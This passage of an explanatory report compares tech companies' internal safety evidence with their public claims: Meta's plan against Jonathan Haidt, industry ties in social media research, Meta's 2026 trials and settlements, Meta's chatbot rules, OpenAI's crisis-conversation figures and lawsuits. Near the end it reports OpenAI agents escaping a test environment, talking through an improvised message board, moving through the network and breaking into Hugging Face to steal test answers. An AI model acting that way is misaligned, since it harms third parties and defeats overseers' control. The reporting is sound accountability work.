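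One executive hoped to "get Gellman to write a take-down piece", presumably meaning Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who had criticised Haidt's research. Gelman says nobody at the company ever contacted him about Haidt, according to Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*. He called the discussions "absolutely horrible". Facebook has funded his research in the past, as De Bruyckere (2026) noted in *Meta wilde wetenschappers tegen Jonathan Haidt opzetten*, but he says the company never approached him about studying social media and young people's mental health.

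Candice Odgers, the psychologist who had questioned the leaked Instagram slides, complained that The Times of London had implied that Meta paid her to criticise Haidt. She says the company has never approached her to shape what she says in public. Heer found no direct reference to her in the minutes and noted that the newspaper hadn't said she was paid. In 2021, more than a year before the meetings, she was already telling reporters that the evidence of harm was weak, which also supports her account.

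The researcher danah boyd, who writes her name without capitals, has long studied teenagers' use of technology and also disagrees with Haidt. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) says she knew nothing of the plan and has never worked for Meta, which she considers "unethical to the core". She did spend much of her career at other technology companies. She also says representatives of the National Academies told her she couldn't speak to their committee members because Haidt had told them she was a corporate shill. If her account is right, suspicion of industry money had already kept a critic out of a scientific discussion.

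These denials are credible, and no published document contradicts them. Meta could still have influenced academics without their knowledge, for example if a friend sent them a hostile article about Haidt that had come from the company. But there is no evidence that this happened either. In any case, whether Odgers is right that studies find little connection between social media use and depression depends on the studies. The plan has clearly harmed independent critics of Haidt, who now have to explain that nobody recruited them.

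### Industry ties in published research

Suspicion of academics who study social media is harder to settle because journals often don't show who has worked with the companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Bak-Coleman, West, O'Connor and a fourth author (2026), examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals.

They searched public records to see whether each of the 1,210 people who wrote the papers had received funding from, worked for or done joint research with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They called a tie "disclosable" if it fell within the period covered by the journal's competing-interests policy, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A paper counted if at least one author had a disclosable tie.

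| What they measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a disclosable tie among the authors | 49% |
| Papers from which a reader could identify a tie | 20% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a disclosable tie | 42% |
| Papers handled by an academic editor with a disclosable tie (where there was an academic editor) | 35% |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% |

Only 21% of the researchers had ties, but 49% of the papers did, because a paper counts if even one author has a tie. The share of papers therefore rises quickly with the number of authors. If each author independently had a 20% chance of a tie, about half of all three-author papers would include at least one author with a tie (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

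The definition is also broad enough to include someone who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the new paper was about Facebook. Gelman's past funding might count too, if it was recent enough, although he is appalled by what Meta discussed. A tie is a reason for disclosure but much weaker evidence that a company influenced a paper's conclusions.

However, when Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared their public data with editors' CVs, the data had captured only 14% of the years in which a company funded an editor. Their search could not detect consulting work, share ownership or unrestricted gifts. Their estimate that 80% of papers had a tie among the authors, editors or reviewers is less certain, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

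The study covers only a few prestigious journals, and its authors have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so other researchers can't easily check it. They disclose modest links of their own, including a 2018 Meta grant of $50,000 that listed one of them as senior personnel but paid him nothing.

Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. In mental health research, their share was close to the overall 49%. This pattern would make sense if companies preferred to blame users rather than product design, but the study can't show what caused it. Companies may steer researchers towards certain subjects, or fund people who were already working on them.

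The second process requires no dishonesty. An earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), calls it industrial selection. Suppose ten scientists honestly favour ten different methods, and a company funds the two whose methods rarely find harm. Those two publish more, get better jobs and train more students, so the field shifts towards their methods even though nobody has changed their mind.

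The same paper argues that Meta's researchers have used looser statistical standards for benefits than for harms. One internal study of well-being accepted results with up to a 10% probability of arising by chance if there was no real effect. In the 2020 election project, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform had a probability of 1.5% by the same measure, but was no longer statistically significant once researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. That correction is good practice, and outside academics had the final say over the election research, so the better criticism is of the lenient standard that Meta's staff applied to benefits.

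### Whether leaks discourage research

If a company's own studies end up in newspapers and courtrooms, it has a reason to stop doing them. For example, a study might be worth $10 million to a company by improving its product, but have a one in ten chance of leaking and adding $200 million to a court award. The expected cost is $20 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't run the study. A rival that had never looked for the problem would avoid that cost.

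The VR researchers' evidence gives this argument some support. Sattizahn says the 2021 leak "triggered" the lockdown of research at Meta. Savage says managers presented the new rules as protection for researchers if their work leaked, and that a lawyer told her the aim was to "mitigate risk" to the company. Meta explained internally that it must balance its "culture of openness" against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics". It told The Washington Post the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful for product decisions.

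But the leak can't fully explain why Meta restricted its research. Meta dropped Project Mercury before Haugen copied her documents, and by Horwitz's account Facebook was already becoming more guarded before she left. The company also continued some research afterwards, as its 180 approved studies show, but it seems mainly to have tightened control over what researchers could ask and who could read the answers. The leak also can't have made Meta much less open with the public, which would have known almost nothing about the earlier research without it.

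The argument is also weaker where a company's legal trouble comes from deception. A company that publishes an unfavourable study and stops making claims that conflict with it has deceived nobody. Publication wouldn't protect it from every lawsuit, because some plaintiffs argue that a company knew of a danger and failed to act, and those cases do give lawyers a reason to prefer that the company not know.

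Leniency toward companies that conceal their findings would encourage concealment without making research more attractive. It would be better to penalise companies that fail to investigate. In the example above, running the study leaves the company $10 million worse off on average. If a regulator fined it $15 million for failing to study an obvious risk, running the study would be cheaper. Courts could have a similar effect by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have discovered, or by counting prompt publication in their favour.

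Independent research would reduce the public's reliance on what a company chooses to study. Meta announced a programme for such research, the Instagram Data Access Pilot, in January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, selects the proposals, but Sattizahn argues that Meta keeps an effective veto because it evaluates each request for data. The programme also excludes posts and messages, so researchers can learn how long a teenager used Instagram but not what the teenager saw.

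Senator Chris Coons has co-led a bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that would give independent researchers ways to study platforms. Sattizahn thinks that only a government mandate would work, and that vetted researchers need detailed usage records in a secure setting. Privacy is an obstacle, but he believes that removing names and controlling access would make the risk low. A mandate would also have to cover experiments, because only Meta can change a feature for some users and compare them with everyone else.

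## What the 2026 trials and settlement established

Lawsuits have let outsiders question Meta's executives under oath about the company's safety claims. In 2026, two New Mexico juries found that Meta had misled the public, a Los Angeles jury found it negligent, and the company agreed to pay other states up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The New Mexico verdicts are the strongest official support so far for the view that Meta's public statements were sometimes deceptive as well as incomplete. But jurors don't explain their reasons, and the largest penalty depends on a disputed way of counting violations.

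### How a misleading statement becomes a legal claim

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices and sets fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). A company breaks the Act if it knowingly makes a false or misleading statement that could deceive someone, or deceives people by leaving out an important fact. The Act also bans "unconscionable" practices, meaning those that take advantage of people's lack of knowledge or experience to a grossly unfair degree.

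Negligence is carelessness that injures someone, so a company can be negligent without saying anything false. The table compares the two claims as they applied to Meta.

| What the jury must decide | Deception (New Mexico) | Negligence (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company mislead anyone? | Its statement or omission must at least tend to mislead. | This isn't required. |
| Did someone suffer harm? | This isn't required for a state penalty. | Carelessness must have been a substantial factor in a particular person's harm. |
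| What did the company know? | It knew, or with reasonable care would have known, that the statement was misleading. | It knew, or should have known, of the danger. |
| Who receives the money? | The state | The injured person |

Suppose a company says its app is safe for teenagers, but its own survey shows that one in eight of them receives unwanted sexual advances every week. In a deception case, the survey is evidence that the company knew its claim was misleading. In a negligence case, it is evidence that the company knew of a danger and should have dealt with it, but the plaintiff must also prove that the danger hurt them.

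In both kinds of case, the jury only has to find the claim more likely true than not. A verdict is better evidence than a lawyer's allegation because both sides could present documents and question witnesses. But it is still a judgement on the evidence in one trial, and a higher court can overturn it.

### New Mexico's child safety verdict

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. State investigators had created accounts posing as children, and recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, reported that jurors considered specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety. They also had a checklist of matters that the state said Meta had failed to disclose, including:

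- its problems enforcing the ban on users under 13
- how common posts about teenage suicide were
- how its algorithms gave priority to sensational or harmful posts

Meta's lawyers said that the company discloses the risks and tries to remove harmful material, but that some gets through. This is a serious defence to a deception claim, since a company that admits its filters are imperfect hasn't promised perfect safety. The jury rejected that defence on March 24, 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks. Jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had exploited children's inexperience. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was "clear about the challenges" and would appeal, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*.

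Jurors based the $375 million penalty on a count of young users. Judge Bryan Biedscheid told them to determine how many New Mexicans under 18 had used a platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. MLex reported that the jury found 37,500 violations and reached a similar conclusion on the unconscionable practice claim, which doubled the fine. The total was 75,000 violations at $5,000 each.

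Meta could have faced a fine of more than $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). At $5,000 each, that would be over 400,000 violations, so the jury accepted less than a fifth of them. An average of about 180,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's figure of 37,500 is about a fifth of that average, but a smaller share of all the teenagers who used it at some point in those years. Nobody can measure directly how many would have stayed away if they had known more, so the figure is a rough judgement. It also doesn't show which statements or omissions the jurors thought most serious.

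### The judge's ruling on harm

In May, Biedscheid held a second trial, this one without a jury, to decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health or safety. In August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, News From The States reported. That brought the total in the case to $942 million. He also ordered new safeguards, including age verification and time limits.

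New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several internal documents, including a 2019 report on Instagram which stated that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". This means that about a quarter of the accounts Instagram recommended to suspected child predators belonged to teenagers, not that it recommended a quarter of all teenagers to predators. The figure is still alarming, because Instagram's software was helping suspected predators find teenagers.

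In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. One employee's message is weaker evidence than a study, and the percentage doesn't show how many such connections there were. According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram showed signs of problematic use over one week. Meta doesn't accept that social media addiction exists, but its executives acknowledged "problematic use" at trial.

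Biedscheid found that problematic social media use is a cause of New Mexico's youth mental health crisis, while noting evidence that family, neighbourhood conditions and many other factors also matter. Researchers disagree about how large a part social media plays. The ruling doesn't settle that dispute, because a judge has to decide on the evidence presented in court and can't wait for better studies.

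### The Los Angeles verdict

On March 25, the day after New Mexico's first verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a negligence claim by a plaintiff identified as K.G.M. It awarded a total of $6 million against Meta and YouTube. On Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, jurors answered yes to three questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
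2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?

Jurors could answer yes to the third question if they thought Meta knew or should have known of the danger, so their answer does not establish that Meta actually knew. Under that wording, a company gains less by avoiding research that might reveal a danger.

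These answers also don't address whether Meta's public statements were honest. They concern harm to one person, so they don't contradict the deactivation experiment's finding that leaving Instagram had only a tiny average benefit.

The case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. The verdict doesn't bind other juries, but there are thousands of such claims. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

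### The states' trial in Oakland

The next major trial, which concerned Meta's honesty more directly, began in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented the case for a group of 29 states. The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. They also alleged that it had illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, told jurors that the company had been sensitive to the risks, had tried to address them and had not deceived anyone.

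Arturo Béjar was one of the states' main witnesses. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that he disputed a Facebook post that Zuckerberg had written after Haugen's disclosures. Zuckerberg had called it "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety and well-being. "Based on my experience at Meta, that is not an accurate statement," Béjar testified. He said that Meta almost always chose growth and revenue over safety, and that only Zuckerberg could have changed this.

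Béjar's opinion carries weight because he worked at the company for eight years and dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times. But a claim about a whole company's priorities is hard to prove or disprove, since Meta can cite safety projects it paid for and Béjar can cite others it blocked. His evidence about Instagram's surveys of bad experiences is more useful because jurors can compare specific results with what Meta published.

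On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer asked Béjar whether he had solved any of the problems he had worked on. Béjar said his colleagues were well qualified and that none of the problems had been solved. This supports Meta's argument that the problems are difficult, but a company that knows it hasn't solved a problem should be careful about how it advertises its solutions.

Béjar called some of Meta's safety features "designed to fail" because users have to turn them on. He compared them to an airbag that a driver must switch on before every journey. His example was Instagram's "quiet mode", which can mute notifications.

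The states made a similar point when they questioned Mosseri on August 25 about "Take a Break", a feature that prompts users to close Instagram. According to *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026), they accused him of promoting the feature publicly when very few teenagers used it. Mosseri defended the company's record on child safety.

The number of teenagers who use a feature limits how much good it can do. Suppose 2% of teenagers use break reminders, and each of them spends 15 minutes less a day on the app. Average daily use among all teenagers would fall by 18 seconds. A company could truthfully report that most teenagers who turned on the reminders kept them on, which might lead parents to think the feature was protecting far more children than it was.

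If the states are right about the low uptake, Mosseri left out something that parents would have wanted to know. The published accounts of his testimony don't give the uptake figure, so it isn't possible to say how misleading his statements were. A lawyer's question isn't evidence, and the case settled the next day, before the jury could rule on the issue or Zuckerberg could testify. Béjar's testimony has more weight than an allegation because he gave it under oath and faced cross-examination, but it is not a finding.

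### What Meta agreed to

The settlement covers 52 attorneys general from Washington, D.C., states and US territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions on teenagers and comparable payments. Meta would then also have to tighten its own limits on teenagers' use.

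The payments run over ten years. If Meta spreads the guaranteed part evenly, it will pay $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The full $17.1 billion would come to about 0.9% of that revenue a year.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on August 26, the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. At the hearing she questioned lawyers about the terms and raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Florida refused to sign because it thought the settlement wasn't tough enough, and New Mexico also stayed out. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

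Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It must also offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised and hide like counts on their accounts by default. These defaults address Béjar's airbag objection, because teenagers get the protection without turning anything on. But when Instagram tested hidden likes in Project Daisy, users barely felt better, so hiding like counts may help less than parents expect.

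Two parts of the agreement deal with what Meta tells people. One bars it from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. Consumer law already prohibits such statements, but a court order lets the states take a violation back to the judge who approved the order instead of starting a new case. The ban would clearly cover a misleading claim about "Take a Break". It may not cover a general assurance that the platform is safe, or the use of prevalence figures to support one.

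Meta must also pay for an independent auditor, chosen jointly with the states. The auditor can interview staff and examine raw data, internal documents and communications. A committee of up to six attorney general offices will receive the results. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but other recommendations aren't binding.

An auditor could check how many teenagers use a safety feature while Meta is still promoting it, a check the states lacked in the past. However, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checks on Meta's statements but warned that the public is unlikely to see the data. Parents will have to rely on the attorneys general to act if the auditor finds Meta's claims are wrong.

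Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement shows what Meta was willing to pay and change to end the case, but it doesn't show that the states were right. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A 2% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $28 billion, so a company that was 98% sure of winning could still sensibly pay $17.1 billion to settle.

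Legal experts thought a $1.4 trillion penalty unlikely, if not impossible. If Meta's lawyers thought $50 billion was the realistic maximum, paying $17.1 billion to settle would make financial sense only if they saw at least a roughly one-in-three chance of losing that much, or badly wanted to avoid further testimony. Outsiders don't know what the lawyers estimated, so the size of the settlement is poor evidence of guilt.

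### New Mexico's second verdict

New Mexico had also sued in 2021 over Facebook's statements about privacy and content moderation. Much of that case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz. On September 25, 2026, after a two-week trial in Santa Fe, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading (Knauth and Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

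Press accounts disagree about the moderation claims. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported that the state had failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content, including COVID-19 misinformation. Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*, reported that jurors had found wilful violations in all five categories of statement:

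- users' control of their data
- misinformation
- hate speech
- equal enforcement of the rules
- the investigation that Facebook promised after Cambridge Analytica

The numbers largely reconcile the two reports. Jurors answered 34 questions and sided with the state on 31. That fits 29 questions about statements, of which the state won 26, and five about unconscionable practices, one per category, all of which it won. The state therefore lost on three statements, presumably including the ones about removing harmful content, but won on others in every category. The later court judgment also lists misinformation, hate speech and equal enforcement among the subjects of the 26 misleading statements, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

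The jury found that Facebook had wilfully misled people about whether it enforced its rules equally. This verdict bears on cross-check, the system that gave prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed. Zuckerberg had denied in recorded testimony that the list of these users undercut Facebook's public promise to remove rule-breaking posts without exception, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Testifies List Of Kid-Glove Users Not A Problem*. The verdict agrees with Facebook's internal documents and with what Meta later told its Oversight Board.

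Conclusions about hate speech are harder to draw because the published accounts don't identify the statements that jurors found misleading. According to Schuettler, Facebook argued at trial that it removes 99% of content that violates its standards. This figure is probably the proactive rate. If Facebook's lawyers described it as Schuettler reported, they confused it with the removal rate, which Facebook staff had put at a few percent for hate speech.

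### The $25 billion penalty

On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion. He calculated that the law allowed up to $219.5 billion, or $5,000 for each of almost 43.9 million violations. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the reduced penalty comes to about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35–40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

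Mathew found that Facebook continued to make promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Mathew also quoted an email from Zuckerberg about a privacy change. Zuckerberg wrote that users should be able to adjust their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". These findings are stronger evidence of deception than the size of the penalty, because Mathew compared particular promises with what the company knew and did.

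Over 18 million of the violations concerned Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others concerned users' control of their data. The $25 billion therefore does not measure how badly Facebook misled people about moderation.

The violations far outnumber New Mexico's 2.1 million people because the jury counted each misleading statement once for every person in its potential audience in the state. On average, each of the 26 statements counted as about 1.7 million violations. The jury in the child safety case counted only young people whose decision to use a platform depended on what Meta had failed to tell them. If it had counted all 180,000 teenage Instagram users for each of ten misleading statements, it would have reached 1.8 million violations and a maximum penalty of $9 billion.

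Meta's appeal will probably focus on this difference. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Reuters that the penalty is most vulnerable because the state counted people without proving that they had seen or relied on the statements. If an appeals court found that only one in ten had seen each statement, the maximum would fall to about $22 billion, less than Meta now owes. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suspected "a lot of duplicative counting" and asked how many times the same company can fool one person.

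Meta also argues that the penalty violates constitutional limits on excessive fines. Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, says the size alone doesn't make it unlawful, because the legislature allowed a fine for every wilful violation. But New Mexico's penalty is more than 50 times the combined $459 million that 46 other states and two territories settled for over the summer. A higher court could reduce the penalty and still uphold the finding that Meta deceived people.

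Torrez said an appeal could take three or four years, and interest of 15% a year adds about $10.3 million a day. Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor that the state wants.

Inserra (2026) objects in *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty* (Cato Institute) that every platform will sometimes fall short of its promises to moderate. He expects companies to respond by promising less and taking down more. Promising less would be an improvement where the promises were untrue. Facebook, for example, could have told the public how cross-check worked without removing any more posts.

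His prediction that companies will take down more posts is less convincing, because the jury judged Facebook's statements, and a company that removes more posts can still exaggerate its success. But penalties this large could lead companies to stop publishing moderation figures, since nobody can sue them over figures they don't release. Lawmakers could prevent that by requiring companies to publish certain figures, such as how many teenagers use each safety feature.

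## AI developers: internal safety findings and public statements

AI companies also hold most of the evidence about how safe their products are. Leaked rules for Meta's chatbots conflict with the company's stated policies, and OpenAI's own report on a hacking incident in July 2026 undercuts one of its earlier assurances. Most other accusations are untested claims in lawsuits or the opinions of people who resigned. Some AI developers publish unflattering results much sooner than Meta did with Instagram, though outsiders can't tell how much they leave out.

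### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed it to give false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025) reported that one acceptable reply described a child's body as "a work of art".

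Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Zafar reports in *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids* that the company removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were mistakes and inconsistent with the company's policies. His explanation is hard to accept because the document itself set policy, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

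The document contains rules, not research findings. It shows what Meta was prepared to let its chatbots say to children, but not how many children had such conversations. Even so, the rules differ greatly from Stone's description of Meta's policies. Senator Josh Hawley complained in a letter to Zuckerberg that Meta had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light" (Hawley 2025).

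Ten days later, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, about chatbots and children. The letter cited Meta's document alongside complaints about other chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The document is evidence only about Meta, and the other 11 companies may have had much stricter rules.

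The software developer Simon Willison was frustrated that the rules were secret, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how a chatbot can be expected to behave (Willison (2025)). OpenAI does publish a rulebook, the Model Spec, so anyone can compare ChatGPT's answers with it. This comparison is only useful if staff follow the same rulebook. TikTok's internal policies, for example, allowed videos that its public guidelines mostly prohibited.

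### OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society, so the estimate amounts to more than 1.2 million people a week.

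OpenAI published two other estimates, along with scores from tests of how well its models handled difficult conversations. The table gives the share of conversations in which each version of its GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted.

| Subject of the conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
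| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since many people presumably turn to it because they are already in distress.

OpenAI warned that its detection system makes mistakes, which matter a lot when the conversations it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million users discuss suicidal plans, and the system flags 900 of them along with 600 other users by mistake. It would report 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, when the true figure is 0.1%, and 40% of the people it flagged would not have discussed suicidal plans.

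OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare", which is fair for a single conversation but could make readers underestimate how many people were involved. Meta's prevalence figures could have the same effect. However, OpenAI published the share of users as well as the share of messages, so readers could work out the number of people. Meta's regular reports did not give the share of users for bullying on Instagram.

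In its post, OpenAI estimated that the update cut the rate of unsatisfactory ChatGPT responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself. If 10% of responses had been unsatisfactory before the update, 3.5% still were afterward, and if 2% had been, 0.7% still were. Assuming ChatGPT gave each of the 1.2 million people one response about suicide or self-harm a week, 42,000 responses a week would still be unsatisfactory in the first case and 8,400 in the second.

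The test scores can't fill that gap, because OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. The responses are also hard to judge. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI published the earlier model's poor scores only once it had a better model to compare it with. It had released the earlier model in August, so people in crisis had been using it for weeks. The automated tests were new, and OpenAI may not have had the scores sooner. But a developer that publishes bad results only after fixing the problem will always seem to be improving, and its users won't learn about a weakness while it affects them.

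### The states' lawsuits over ChatGPT

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. They alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accused OpenAI of misleading people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately.

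That accusation about testing most resembles the cases against Meta, but whether OpenAI tested "adequately" is a matter of opinion. The states will have a much stronger case if they can show that OpenAI made a specific statement about its testing when an internal result contradicted it. Discovery may produce such results, but for now the accusation is unproven. Florida, which sued in June, alleged more specifically that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If Florida can prove this, OpenAI's conduct would look much like Facebook's.

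OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The first point compares OpenAI with its competitors but doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. The second resembles the defence that failed for Meta in New Mexico's child safety trial. OpenAI can at least cite its October 2025 post, which warned that in rare cases the model "may not behave as intended" in conversations about suicide.

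OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune noted that all of the states' allegations might predate it. The new version could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now, but it doesn't affect whether earlier statements were misleading. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some protections in the teenage version didn't work as intended. The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until the company had a safe product for teenagers.

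### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over a different danger. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack computer systems. The models were working as agents, meaning they could take many actions on their own, such as running programs. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

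OpenAI published its first statement on July 21. In it, OpenAI (2026) described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment". A technical report that the company released on August 26 shows that staff had already seen the isolation fail. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents access the internet without permission. It also saw an agent use an improvised message board, which agents had created inside a software storage tool.
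- On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI may have designed the environment to be "highly isolated", but that phrase poorly described how it had worked since May. The people who wrote the July statement may not have known about the earlier warnings, but evidence from OpenAI itself still shows a gap between the public claim and internal knowledge. The company corrected the record within about five weeks and conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

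Accounts of who discovered the breach differ. OpenAI's July statement said its security team had found the unusual activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it didn't learn of its loss of control until Hugging Face informed it days later. *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026) also describes a delay. These accounts could all be true if staff noticed unusual activity but didn't connect it to Hugging Face. In that case, the July statement overstated how well OpenAI's monitoring had worked.

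OpenAI said in late July that its review had found nothing else as severe as the breach of Hugging Face's servers. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). Probing a site is less severe than breaking into its servers, so the finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, but it shows that outsiders could find earlier activity in Hugging Face's records.

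California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or what it counts as losing control, which might range from an agent opening one forbidden web page to an agent breaking into a company.

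OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The reply shows that OpenAI disclosed a lot about Hugging Face, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company withheld details of the other incidents. OpenAI could do so by listing each incident and saying what the agent did, when staff noticed and whether it affected anyone outside the company.

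The potential penalty depends on how the court counts violations, as in New Mexico's judgment against Meta. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Eighty violations would cost one defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counted one misleading statement once for each of California's roughly 39 million residents, the maximum would be about $97.5 billion.

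### What departing staff said

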